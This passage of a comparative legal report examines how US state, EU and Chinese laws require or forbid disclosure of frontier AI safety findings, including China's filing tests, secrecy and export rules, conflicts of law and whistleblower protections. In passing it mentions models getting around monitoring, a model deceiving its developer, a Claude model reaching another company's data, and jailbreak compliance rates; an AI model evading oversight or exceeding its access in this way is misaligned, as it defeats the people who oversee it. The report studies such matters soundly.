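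For example, the office could propose that developers publish a short account of each incident after fixing the problem. This would not conflict with the public-records exemption, which covers only the state's copy of a report. But the office would probably have to write its own redaction rules, because the RAISE Act's grounds for redaction apply to documents that developers publish under section 1421.

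Developers could challenge such a rule by arguing that the office may only "consider" new requirements, not impose them. They could cite *Boreali v. Axelrod*, in which New York's highest court struck down a smoking ban in 1987 because a health agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The office could answer that the same section authorises it to adopt rules implementing the act, and that there would be little point in considering requirements it could never adopt. That answer is good for the examples in the text, but would be less convincing if the office required developers to publish full test results.

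The office, which is still very new, does not appear to have proposed any such rule by early December 2026. The governor announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. For now, the act requires it to publish a list of the large developers that have registered.

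StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models. These audits would produce many new findings, and the state legislature would have to decide who could read them.

### Findings that only a regulator has made

Suppose the AI Office repeats the biology experiment with logging disabled and gets a much worse result than the developer did. The developer cannot publish a result it does not know about. Even if the AI Office tells the developer, California and New York do not require publication, because a foreign regulator's test is not an assessment under the developer's own framework.

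The result could reach the public indirectly. The developer might repeat the test under its framework and then have to summarise the outcome when it released its next model. It could stay silent about the result, but it could not keep telling customers that the model gave novices no real help. Under the Code, it might have to update its Model Report, but this would only send the finding back to the AI Office.

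The AI Office would have stronger options if it considered the danger serious. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. In an emergency, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, although CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models. If a popular model were withdrawn from the European market, the public would notice but might not learn why.

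Neither state act gives officials a similar power to demand access to a model, so their own findings will mostly come from comparing companies' reports. Suppose three developers' internal-use summaries describe models that get around the same kind of monitoring. New York's office could describe the pattern in its annual report, but California's report is too narrow to include it.

New York may also get findings from a new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The state plans to involve more than 80 researchers and give them computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private research project.

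The RAISE Act's exemption covers reports from developers, so it would not by itself keep the centre's own test results secret. The centre could be freer to publish than the AI Office's experts, at least for models that anyone can use. To test an unreleased model, it would need cooperation from the developer, which would probably ask for a confidentiality agreement.

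## What China requires to be filed and kept secret

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public, it has to show the authorities how it tested the chatbot's answers. Those tests mostly concern political content, discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. A company can therefore complete the procedure without telling anyone whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. If the company has found that its model could, no Chinese law automatically makes that finding secret. Several laws restrict particular kinds of information, such as unpatched software flaws and classified material, but companies can still publish a good deal.

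### Who has to file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (AGORA's translation) to file, but do not define the phrase. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers said the phrase generally covered every chatbot and image generator open to the public, and sometimes products meant only for businesses.

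Article 2 exempts models that a company uses only in-house or sells only abroad, so China has no equivalent of the internal-use summaries that California receives.

The authorities also run a lighter procedure, called registration. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the commercial filing agent AppInChina, a company must file if it developed or fine-tuned the model, or runs its own copy. If its application calls a model that another company has already filed, it only has to register. For example, a travel agency would register with the local cyberspace office if it connected its website to DeepSeek's filed service, but it would have to file if it ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers.

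A developer that only publishes model weights for download probably does not have to file, because it does not itself provide a service to the public. DeepSeek publishes weights and also runs a public chatbot, so it files for the chatbot.

### The filing procedure

A public chatbot usually goes through two filings. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm filing with the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and a separate generative AI filing with the CAC's provincial office. The algorithm filing grew out of 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. It includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text the company proposes to make public. Bit Wise's sources considered this filing largely a formality.

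The generative AI filing is harder. In 2024 it worked roughly like this:

1. The company assessed its own service and wrote a security report.
2. It submitted the report with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gave the authorities test accounts, and officials or an outside agency questioned the model.
4. If the answers did not satisfy them, the company adjusted the model and the authorities tested it again.
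5. Once they were satisfied, the company could launch the service and the CAC added it to a public list.

Bit Wise warns that the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing. The sources disagreed about whether the company or the CAC started it, and whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded the paperwork.

Scholars also disagree about whether this is a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang has described it as registration, while Matt Sheehan considers it closer to licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan's view. That makes China stricter than California, New York and the EU in one respect, since the others don't require official approval before a release. But officials learn only about the subjects they test, and everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected those tests to centre on content.

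### What the assessment tests

Companies now follow the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. But its introduction says it supports filing and registration, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to persuade the officials reviewing its service. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter requirements in such a competitive industry.

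The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy
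- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answer in sensitive services such as medicine and finance

An appendix then describes how to test for them.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items of each type by hand; 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand; 98% by software |
| Answers that might contain any of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable in each check |
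| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The questions in the last row are meant to catch a chatbot that avoids trouble by refusing anything political. They must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The company builds the question banks itself and updates them at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week. It repeats its assessment after any important update to the model.

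### Catastrophic risks in the assessment

The 31 risks do not include biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A company could fit some of these under a broader heading. For example, instructions for making a pathogen might count as promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health, or "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations".

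Even a company that took the last heading seriously could pass with a dangerous model. The standard requires at least 50 test questions under that heading, or 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. If all 50 were about pathogens and the model answered every one, it could still score about 97% overall by doing well on the rest. The bank of questions that a model should refuse must include at least 20 under the same heading, or 4% of 500. A model that answered all 20 would probably still pass, though narrowly. The authorities might catch this with their own questions, but only if they asked about pathogens.

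The standard also judges each answer separately, while the biology experiment compares what people can do with the model and without it. A model could do well on the Chinese test and still help a novice a great deal through many harmless-looking answers about laboratory technique. There is no test for loss of control. The closest requirements are regular checks for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model) and monitoring for malicious inputs.

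The technical guidance that preceded the standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), did mention these dangers. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in creating malware and biological or chemical weapons. However, it contained no tests for any of this, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage. The authorities' AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, also discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding and is not part of the filing.

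Officials could still learn of a dangerous capability in two other ways. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their models and supply "necessary technical, data, and other supports" during an inspection, so an official who knew about the biology experiment could probably ask for the results. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user using its service illegally must act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. If a provider discovered someone using its chatbot to plan an attack with a pathogen, it would have to report them even if the plan failed, whereas California's SB 53 would not require a report because no harm had occurred.

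### What the public learns

By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported totals of 988 and 598 as of 30 June.

An entry in the public list gives the model's name, company, province, filing number and a date. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were both on the list by the spring of 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The entries do not include test scores or the number of attempts a model needed to pass. The authorities publish only successful filings, and a company whose model falls short can keep adjusting it and trying again. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a missing model was too risky, is still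 awaiting a decision, or never needed to be filed.

The list is growing by about two services a day. In 2024, when it had no more than 190 entries, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings. Unless the authorities have since hired many more testers, they probably do not examine each new service closely.

Applications must display the name and number of the model they use. The standard also requires providers to tell users about the "limitations of the service", but a provider could probably satisfy that with a line saying that answers may contain errors.

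The assessment reports stay with the authorities. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires everyone who takes part in assessments and inspections, both officials and outside testers, to protect state secrets, commercial secrets, personal privacy and personal information. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 78 of the EU's AI Act because it does not mention the effectiveness of inspections. A bare pass rate may not be a commercial secret, but the measures do not require officials to publish one.

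Someone in China could ask for a report under the State Council's regulations on open government information. The agency can refuse to release a commercial secret unless the company agrees or withholding it would seriously affect the public interest. It can also withhold files from its enforcement work. A request for a full assessment would very probably fail.

Article 19 does not bind the company that wrote the report, so a provider could publish its whole security assessment as long as no other law restricted the contents.

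### Software vulnerabilities

One law that might restrict frontier AI findings is the 2021 rules on security flaws in "network products", which include both hardware and software. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) explains that a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report covers the product and version, the technical features of the flaw and the harm it could do. The ministry then passes the information to other state cybersecurity bodies, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

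People who look for flaws in other companies' products face restrictions on what they can release:

- They cannot normally publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess it with the maker and report to two ministries.
- They cannot publish details of flaws in systems that are currently in use, or exaggerate how dangerous a flaw is.
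- They cannot give unpublished flaws to any foreign organisation or person except the maker of the product.

For an AI company, the clearest case is an ordinary bug, such as a flaw in a chatbot app that exposes other users' conversations. State bodies already collect reports of such flaws. In April 2026, Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) reported a bulletin on them from a national vulnerability database. Sina Finance's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) reports that the same database has a section for AI security and has honoured the security company 360 for finding and reporting flaws.

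It is less clear whether the rules cover a jailbreak, a phrasing that gets a model to answer a question it normally refuses. A developer could argue that a jailbreak is a weakness in the model's training, not a defect in a software product. An official could reply that it is a vulnerability because it lets an outsider defeat a security control. The cautious course is to report it. The biology result is less likely to be covered, because a model that can provide too much information about pathogens does not have a software flaw.

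These rules matter most when a model is good at hacking. If a Chinese developer tested its new model on widely used programs and the model found 40 unknown flaws, the developer could probably publish that number. It could also tell an American software company about the flaws in that company's own product. But it could not give the technical details to the EU's AI Office or a foreign evaluator until those details had lawfully become public.

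Much of this is ordinary good practice, since security researchers everywhere try to give makers time to fix a flaw. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* singled out two parts as controversial, the early report to the state and the limits on what researchers can publish. The fines are small, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a maker and 100,000 yuan for other organisations that find flaws, but the authorities can also suspend a finder's business or revoke its licences.

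### Cybersecurity incidents

China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services through one in mainland China, so they cover AI companies. An incident is an event that damages a network, an information system or its data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Causes include attacks, human error and faulty software.

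The operator must report an incident if it is at least "relatively major". Two of the thresholds for that level are a leak of more than a million people's personal information and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. Most companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The operator must also file a full account of the causes, the damage and the lessons within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

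If someone copied the weights of a leading Chinese model without permission, its developer might have to report the theft within hours, depending on whether losing exclusive control of the weights counts as a direct loss of 5 million yuan. In California, the developer would have to report the theft only if someone was hurt as a result.

The Chinese measures are much less useful for misbehaviour by the model itself. If a model deceived its developer without damaging any system or data, the deception would not be an incident under the measures. An intrusion like the most damaging Claude one, in which a model gained access to several hundred rows of another company's data, would probably fall below the thresholds.

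The operator does not have to tell the public about an incident, but it may have to tell the people affected. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that when personal information leaks, a company must notify the authorities and the individuals concerned, though it can skip the individuals if it has effectively prevented any harm. The notice describes the information, the cause and the possible damage. Users notified of a breach of a chatbot's logs could therefore make it public within days.

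### State secrets

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, protects matters whose disclosure could harm China's security or interests, including matters in science and technology. A finding about a powerful model becomes a state secret only when a body with the authority to classify it does so. A private developer therefore cannot make its own test report a state secret by marking it "secret".

The law would apply if the developer tested a model for the army, used classified data in a test, or took part in a classified state research project. The developer would then need permission to publish the result or send it abroad. The law would not apply to an experiment that the developer designed, paid for and ran on its own model with public materials, unless an authorised body later classified the result.

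That last possibility makes lawyers cautious because the standard of harm is so broad. State bodies also protect "work secrets", unclassified matters that could cause some harm if leaked. An official's written comments on a filing might qualify. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, the authorities can also punish people who illegally supply foreign organisations with documents or data relating to national security, even if the material is unclassified. A Chinese company would therefore have reason to ask the authorities before sending even an unclassified biological risk report to a foreign evaluator.

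### Requests from foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, so the ban covers test results, transcripts and incident logs even if their content is not sensitive. Fines can reach 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. The Personal Information Protection Law contains the same rule for personal information.

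The California Attorney General is clearly a law enforcement body. The AI Office probably is too, since the Chinese term usually includes regulators that can investigate and punish companies. The status of California's Office of Emergency Services is less clear, because it receives incident reports but does not enforce SB 53.

Article 36 does not cover results that a company publishes. It also does not apply to data stored only outside China, so a developer that ran its safety tests on servers in Singapore and kept the records there could hand them over without breaking this rule. Nor would it stop a Chinese company from sharing results with a private evaluator such as METR, which is not a law enforcement body.

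A separate rule requires companies to pass an official security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told them to or have published a description that covers the data. The results of a developer's own safety tests will rarely qualify, though results from a test that used detailed maps of a power grid might.

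### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, app or API. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

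The controls are aimed at technology, so they would not obviously cover a statement that a model had crossed a danger threshold, which nobody could use to build a model. A detailed report might be covered, because an account of how a company trained its model, or got it to show its full abilities, could teach a foreign reader a controlled technique. Sending a copy of a restricted model to a laboratory in London for testing might also be an export, but letting the laboratory test it through a programming interface would not be.

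The exemption for public technology protects a company that repeats what it has already published. It is less clear whether the exemption also covers publishing a controlled technique for the first time. It seems not to, because the simplified licences would be pointless if every open-source release were exempt as soon as it appeared.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

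### What Chinese developers publish voluntarily

Chinese developers have published findings about severe risks, so these laws evidently do not prevent such disclosure. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbreak could get its R1 model to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. The company also warned that others could weaken the model's protections by training it further.

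The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that develops its own models, has tested for risks close to those that SB 53 covers and the filing standard omits. The first edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models from several companies for risks including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", but could not rule out that most were in a yellow warning zone for biological and chemical risk. An updated edition in February 2026 covered hacking, manipulation, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

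One institute's reports are no substitute for disclosure by the companies with the most widely used models. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that included greater transparency. A year later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D in its *AI Safety Index* and Alibaba Cloud a D minus, compared with a C plus for Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades cover more than disclosure, and the American companies Meta and xAI also received a D, so Chinese secrecy law is unlikely to fully explain the low marks.

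Outsiders can fill part of the gap without any release from Chinese officials, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre has an interest in the comparison, but anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the test.

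## When one law requires disclosure and another forbids it

A developer that sells its models in several jurisdictions seldom has to break one law to obey another. It can usually publish the summary that California requires, send the AI Office a longer report and keep everything else inside the company. Two laws on disclosure can differ in any of these ways:

- *Depth.* One law requires more detail than the other. California wants a summary of the biology result, while the Code of Practice wants the scores, the methods and samples of the model's answers. The developer can write two versions, or publish one long document that satisfies both.
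- *Permission.* One law allows secrecy that the other does not. The Code lets a developer leave commercially sensitive facts out of its public summary even if they are not trade secrets, but that is no ground for a redaction in California. The developer can obey both by not using the European permission.
- *Prohibition.* One law forbids what the other requires. If Chinese authorities classified the biology result as a state secret and California required a summary of it, the developer could not obey both.

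A law requiring disclosure conflicts with a law that forbids it, but not with one that merely permits secrecy. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers facing a US antitrust suit argued that British law allowed their agreements. The US Supreme Court found no conflict because British law did not require those agreements. The EU's Court of Justice had reasoned the same way in *Wood Pulp* (1988), where American exporters relied on a US statute that exempted export cartels from antitrust law but did not require anyone to form one.

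### Whom a duty of confidentiality binds

Giving a finding to the AI Office in confidence does not prevent a company from publishing it in California. Article 78 of the AI Act binds the officials and experts who receive information while applying the act, not a developer that knew its own finding before reporting it. The duties in the California and New York acts are also "cumulative" with those under other laws, so reporting to the AI Office does not excuse a developer from publishing under either state's law.

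A developer that finds a rival's test in the Commission's file can use it only for the proceedings and related cases. But California does not require the developer to publish that test, so the two laws do not conflict.

### A Chinese developer with a secret finding

Suppose Alibaba, whose revenue is far above SB 53's threshold for large developers, trained a frontier model, offered it in California, and learned that the Chinese authorities had classified its biology result. SB 53 would then truly conflict with China's State Secrets Law, because it would require a summary that the Chinese law would forbid, and California does not allow redactions on the basis of foreign law.

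The two laws would conflict only in unusual circumstances. If Alibaba had run the test for the Chinese army and outside its published framework, California would not require a summary. If the test was part of the framework, the company could ask Chinese authorities for permission to publish one sentence saying that the model had crossed a threshold. It could also avoid the disclosure requirement by keeping the model out of California.

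Staying out of the market does not help a developer whose model is already on sale, because the developer would still have to report a critical safety incident to the state. But a brief report could leave out the classified details, so the laws would conflict only if the incident itself was secret.

On unpatched software flaws, Chinese law conflicts less with California's rules than with the EU's. A Chinese developer whose model found such flaws could satisfy both California and China by publishing the number of flaws and withholding the details. But if it had signed the Code, one of the random samples in its Model Report might describe exactly how to exploit a flaw, and China's vulnerability rules would forbid it from sending that sample to the AI Office.

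The developer could argue that the vulnerability rules fall under the Code's exception for national security laws, because they implement China's Cybersecurity Law, which is partly meant to protect national security. The AI Office could answer that the rules are ordinary product security rules. The developer could avoid this dispute by testing its model on flaws that the makers have already fixed. A developer that had not signed the Code could face the same problem if the Commission formally requested its test results.

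### Classified American results

An American developer might hold classified findings because a federal agency helped with a test or because the developer's own model produced them. The US government interprets the Atomic Energy Act to mean that information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. A random sample of a model's answers about nuclear weapons could therefore contain information that the developer cannot legally send to Brussels.

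The Code's exception for national security laws solves the problem for a signatory's Model Report, but the AI Act has no exception for foreign secrets. If the Commission formally requested the classified result, the developer would have to refuse and risk a fine. Article 78 requires EU officials to protect classified information, but American law still forbids a company from giving it to anyone the US government has not authorised.

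The US government could authorise the transfer. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, so the developer's best answer would be to ask the agency to send the result directly. The Commission could also have its own experts test the model with unclassified material, which it would probably prefer to a long dispute over a single result.

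### Contracts that bar disclosure

Governments and outside evaluators often test models under confidentiality agreements. Section 5 of SB 53, which is binding law but not part of the state's codes, makes an exception for some of these agreements. The act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. Under the same section, the act also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

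Suppose a federal agency helps run the biology experiment, and its contract forbids the developer to release the result without consent. If the agency refuses consent, the developer cannot both publish the result and comply with the contract, so California's duty to publish it does not apply. A developer that never asked for consent would have a weaker case for the exemption. The exemption covers only the conflict, so the developer would still have to publish summaries of its other assessments.

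The clause could be abused, because the agency does not need a security reason to demand secrecy. A developer that wanted to withhold an awkward result could agree to broad confidentiality terms and then cite them. Section 5 covers the whole act, so such a contract might also limit protection for employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act has no matching clause. It lets a developer redact a document to comply with federal law, but a contract is not normally a law. The developer would have to argue that federal interests displace its duty under state law, as the Supreme Court held for some military contractors in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. That case concerned liability for a helicopter's design, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to a confidentiality agreement about a commercial model.

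A contract with a private evaluator, or with a foreign body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, does not override either state act. A developer that has promised to keep a result confidential must still publish any summary of it that the act requires. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to break the law, and many confidentiality agreements allow legally required disclosures. The parties can avoid most disputes by writing that exception into the contract before testing starts. An evaluator may be able to stay anonymous, because the acts require the developer to publish the extent of outside involvement but do not mention names.

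### Foreign secrecy laws in American courts

If California's Attorney General demanded test logs that a Chinese developer kept in China, the company could reply that the Data Security Law forbids giving them to a foreign law enforcement body without approval. American courts have heard similar arguments for decades. The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), in which two French state-owned aircraft makers resisted requests for evidence after a crash by citing France's "blocking statute", which forbids people to supply evidence for foreign proceedings except through treaty channels.

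The U.S. Supreme Court held that such a statute does not remove a court's power to order a party before it to produce evidence, even if doing so would break the foreign law. The judge should still consider how important and specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether it could be obtained another way, and which country's interests would suffer more. The French law remains in force and could apply to Mistral AI, the French model developer, if California wanted its test logs for a lawsuit.

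A foreign prohibition can matter more when the court decides on a punishment. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company had tried in good faith to produce bank records but could not produce them all without breaking Swiss secrecy law. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have dismissed the company's case for failing to produce the rest.

Chinese companies have won with a related argument. In 2005, American buyers sued four Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing export prices, and the makers said Chinese law had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. An appeals court held that it had to accept the ministry's account of Chinese law if that account was reasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical*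 in 2018. Courts must give a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but do not have to treat it as conclusive, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*.

The appeals court then read the Chinese rules for itself and concluded in its 2021 opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *In re: Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*, that they had required price-fixing. After weighing both countries' interests, it ordered the dismissal of the case, in which the buyers had won about $148 million. The court considered what Chinese law required on its face, not how severely China punished disobedience. It also asked whether the companies could have *sold* vitamin C while obeying both laws, so it did not expect them to avoid the conflict by leaving the market. In *Aérospatiale*, by contrast, the Supreme Court had stressed that the French companies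 chose to sell in the United States and should compete there on equal terms.

These cases apply to SB 53 only by analogy. *Aérospatiale* concerned evidence for a lawsuit, where a judge can narrow a request or limit who sees the documents, but a transparency report is open to everyone and no judge supervises it. The vitamin C case concerned how far a federal antitrust law applied to conduct abroad, while SB 53 is a state law about what a developer tells the public. The California Legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes, which makes it harder for them to infer an exception for foreign law.

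A better precedent for a foreign developer might be *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi*. California had required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck the law down because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, which favoured voluntary settlements. A Chinese developer could use this argument against SB 53 if Washington and Beijing agreed on how to handle AI safety findings. Without a clear federal policy, a court would probably find that the developer had violated SB 53. The developer might still receive a smaller penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

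### The same argument in the EU

The AI Act makes no exception for a provider whose home country forbids disclosure. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, but a company that withholds results to obey Chinese law does so intentionally. Because fines have to be proportionate, the foreign law is more likely to reduce a fine than to prevent one.

One recent case suggests that EU courts will not readily accept a foreign prohibition as an excuse for withholding information. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' mailboxes held on servers in China. Nuctech argued that Chinese law forbade it to hand them over. In August the President of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. This was an interim ruling in an investigation of foreign subsidies,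 so it does not settle the question for the AI Act.

The Court of Justice showed more sympathy in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), where an EU law stopped a company from obeying a foreign one. The EU forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group did much of its business in the United States, had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts. The court held that a national judge should not force the company to restore them if the consequences would be disproportionate. It also considered it relevant that the company had apparently not asked the Commission for an exemption. A Chinese developer could likewise argue that the consequences of disclosure would be disproportionate, and its case would be stronger if it had first asked Beijing for permission to disclose.

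### Penalties

A developer caught in a true conflict will probably break the law with the lighter penalty. The table gives the maximum for each breach.

| Law | Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A large developer fails to publish or report, misleads the public, or departs from its framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
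| EU AI Act | A model provider breaks its obligations or refuses information or access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, Data Security Law | A company gives data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and loss of its licence; 500,000 yuan for a responsible manager |
| China, Criminal Law | A person publishes state secrets online | 7 years in prison |
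| China, Criminal Law | A person illegally gives state secrets to a foreign organisation | Life in prison, or death in the gravest cases |
| US Espionage Act | A person wilfully gives national defence information to someone not entitled to it | 10 years in prison, more for spying for a foreign government |
| France, blocking statute | A person or company supplies evidence for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels | 6 months in prison and €18,000; €90,000 for a company |

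Companies that break the disclosure laws face fines, but individuals who break the strictest secrecy laws can go to prison. A manager in Hangzhou who had to choose between a $1 million penalty for the company and seven years in prison would not publish the classified result. An American manager who held classified data would refuse to give it to the AI Office for the same reason, even though the European fine could be 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

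The choice is less obvious for ordinary test logs stored in China. The fine under the Data Security Law is far smaller than the European one, but a Chinese company can hardly risk losing its licence at home. If the Commission insisted on getting the logs, the company might withdraw its model from Europe, or the Commission might order it to. Neither California's nor New York's act gives officials a comparable power to remove a model from the market.

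SB 53's cap does not limit what California can recover under other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, penalties for 400 customers could reach $1 million. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement that the RAISE Act requires, or for leaving false information in it.

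### Employees who disclose findings

A confidentiality agreement can stop an employee from disclosing a finding even when no secrecy law applies. SB 53 overrides such agreements for "covered employees", whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies at every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

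Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The act covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list the AI Office, outside evaluators or journalists. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports.

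Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older provision, fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state, federal or local law to a government agency, so a report to the Office of Emergency Services would probably qualify. A report to EU authorities about a breach of the EU's AI Act would not, because the section does not cover foreign law. Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets, which SB 53's protection lacks. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower clause, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects reports to American public bodies.

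A covered employee who sues must first show that the protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Workers cannot waive its protection by contract, and those who follow its rules are not liable for revealing trade secrets. The directive also covers contractors, who could include an evaluator's staff. It does not override the rules on classified information.

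| Recipient | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal channel | Protected | Protected |
| California's Attorney General or a US federal authority | Protected | Not as an official channel |
| The AI Office | Not protected | Protected, for breaches of the AI Act |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not as an official channel |
| The press | Not protected | Protected if official reports brought no adequate action, or if the danger is imminent or obvious |

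An employee's protection depends on where they work as well as what they reveal. The directive operates through the national laws of EU member states, so it protects a researcher in Paris much better than one in San Francisco. An American employee who sent the AI Office evidence that a Model Report was false might have no protection under SB 53 and no practical way to enforce the European rules against an employer in California.

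### The dismissals at OpenAI

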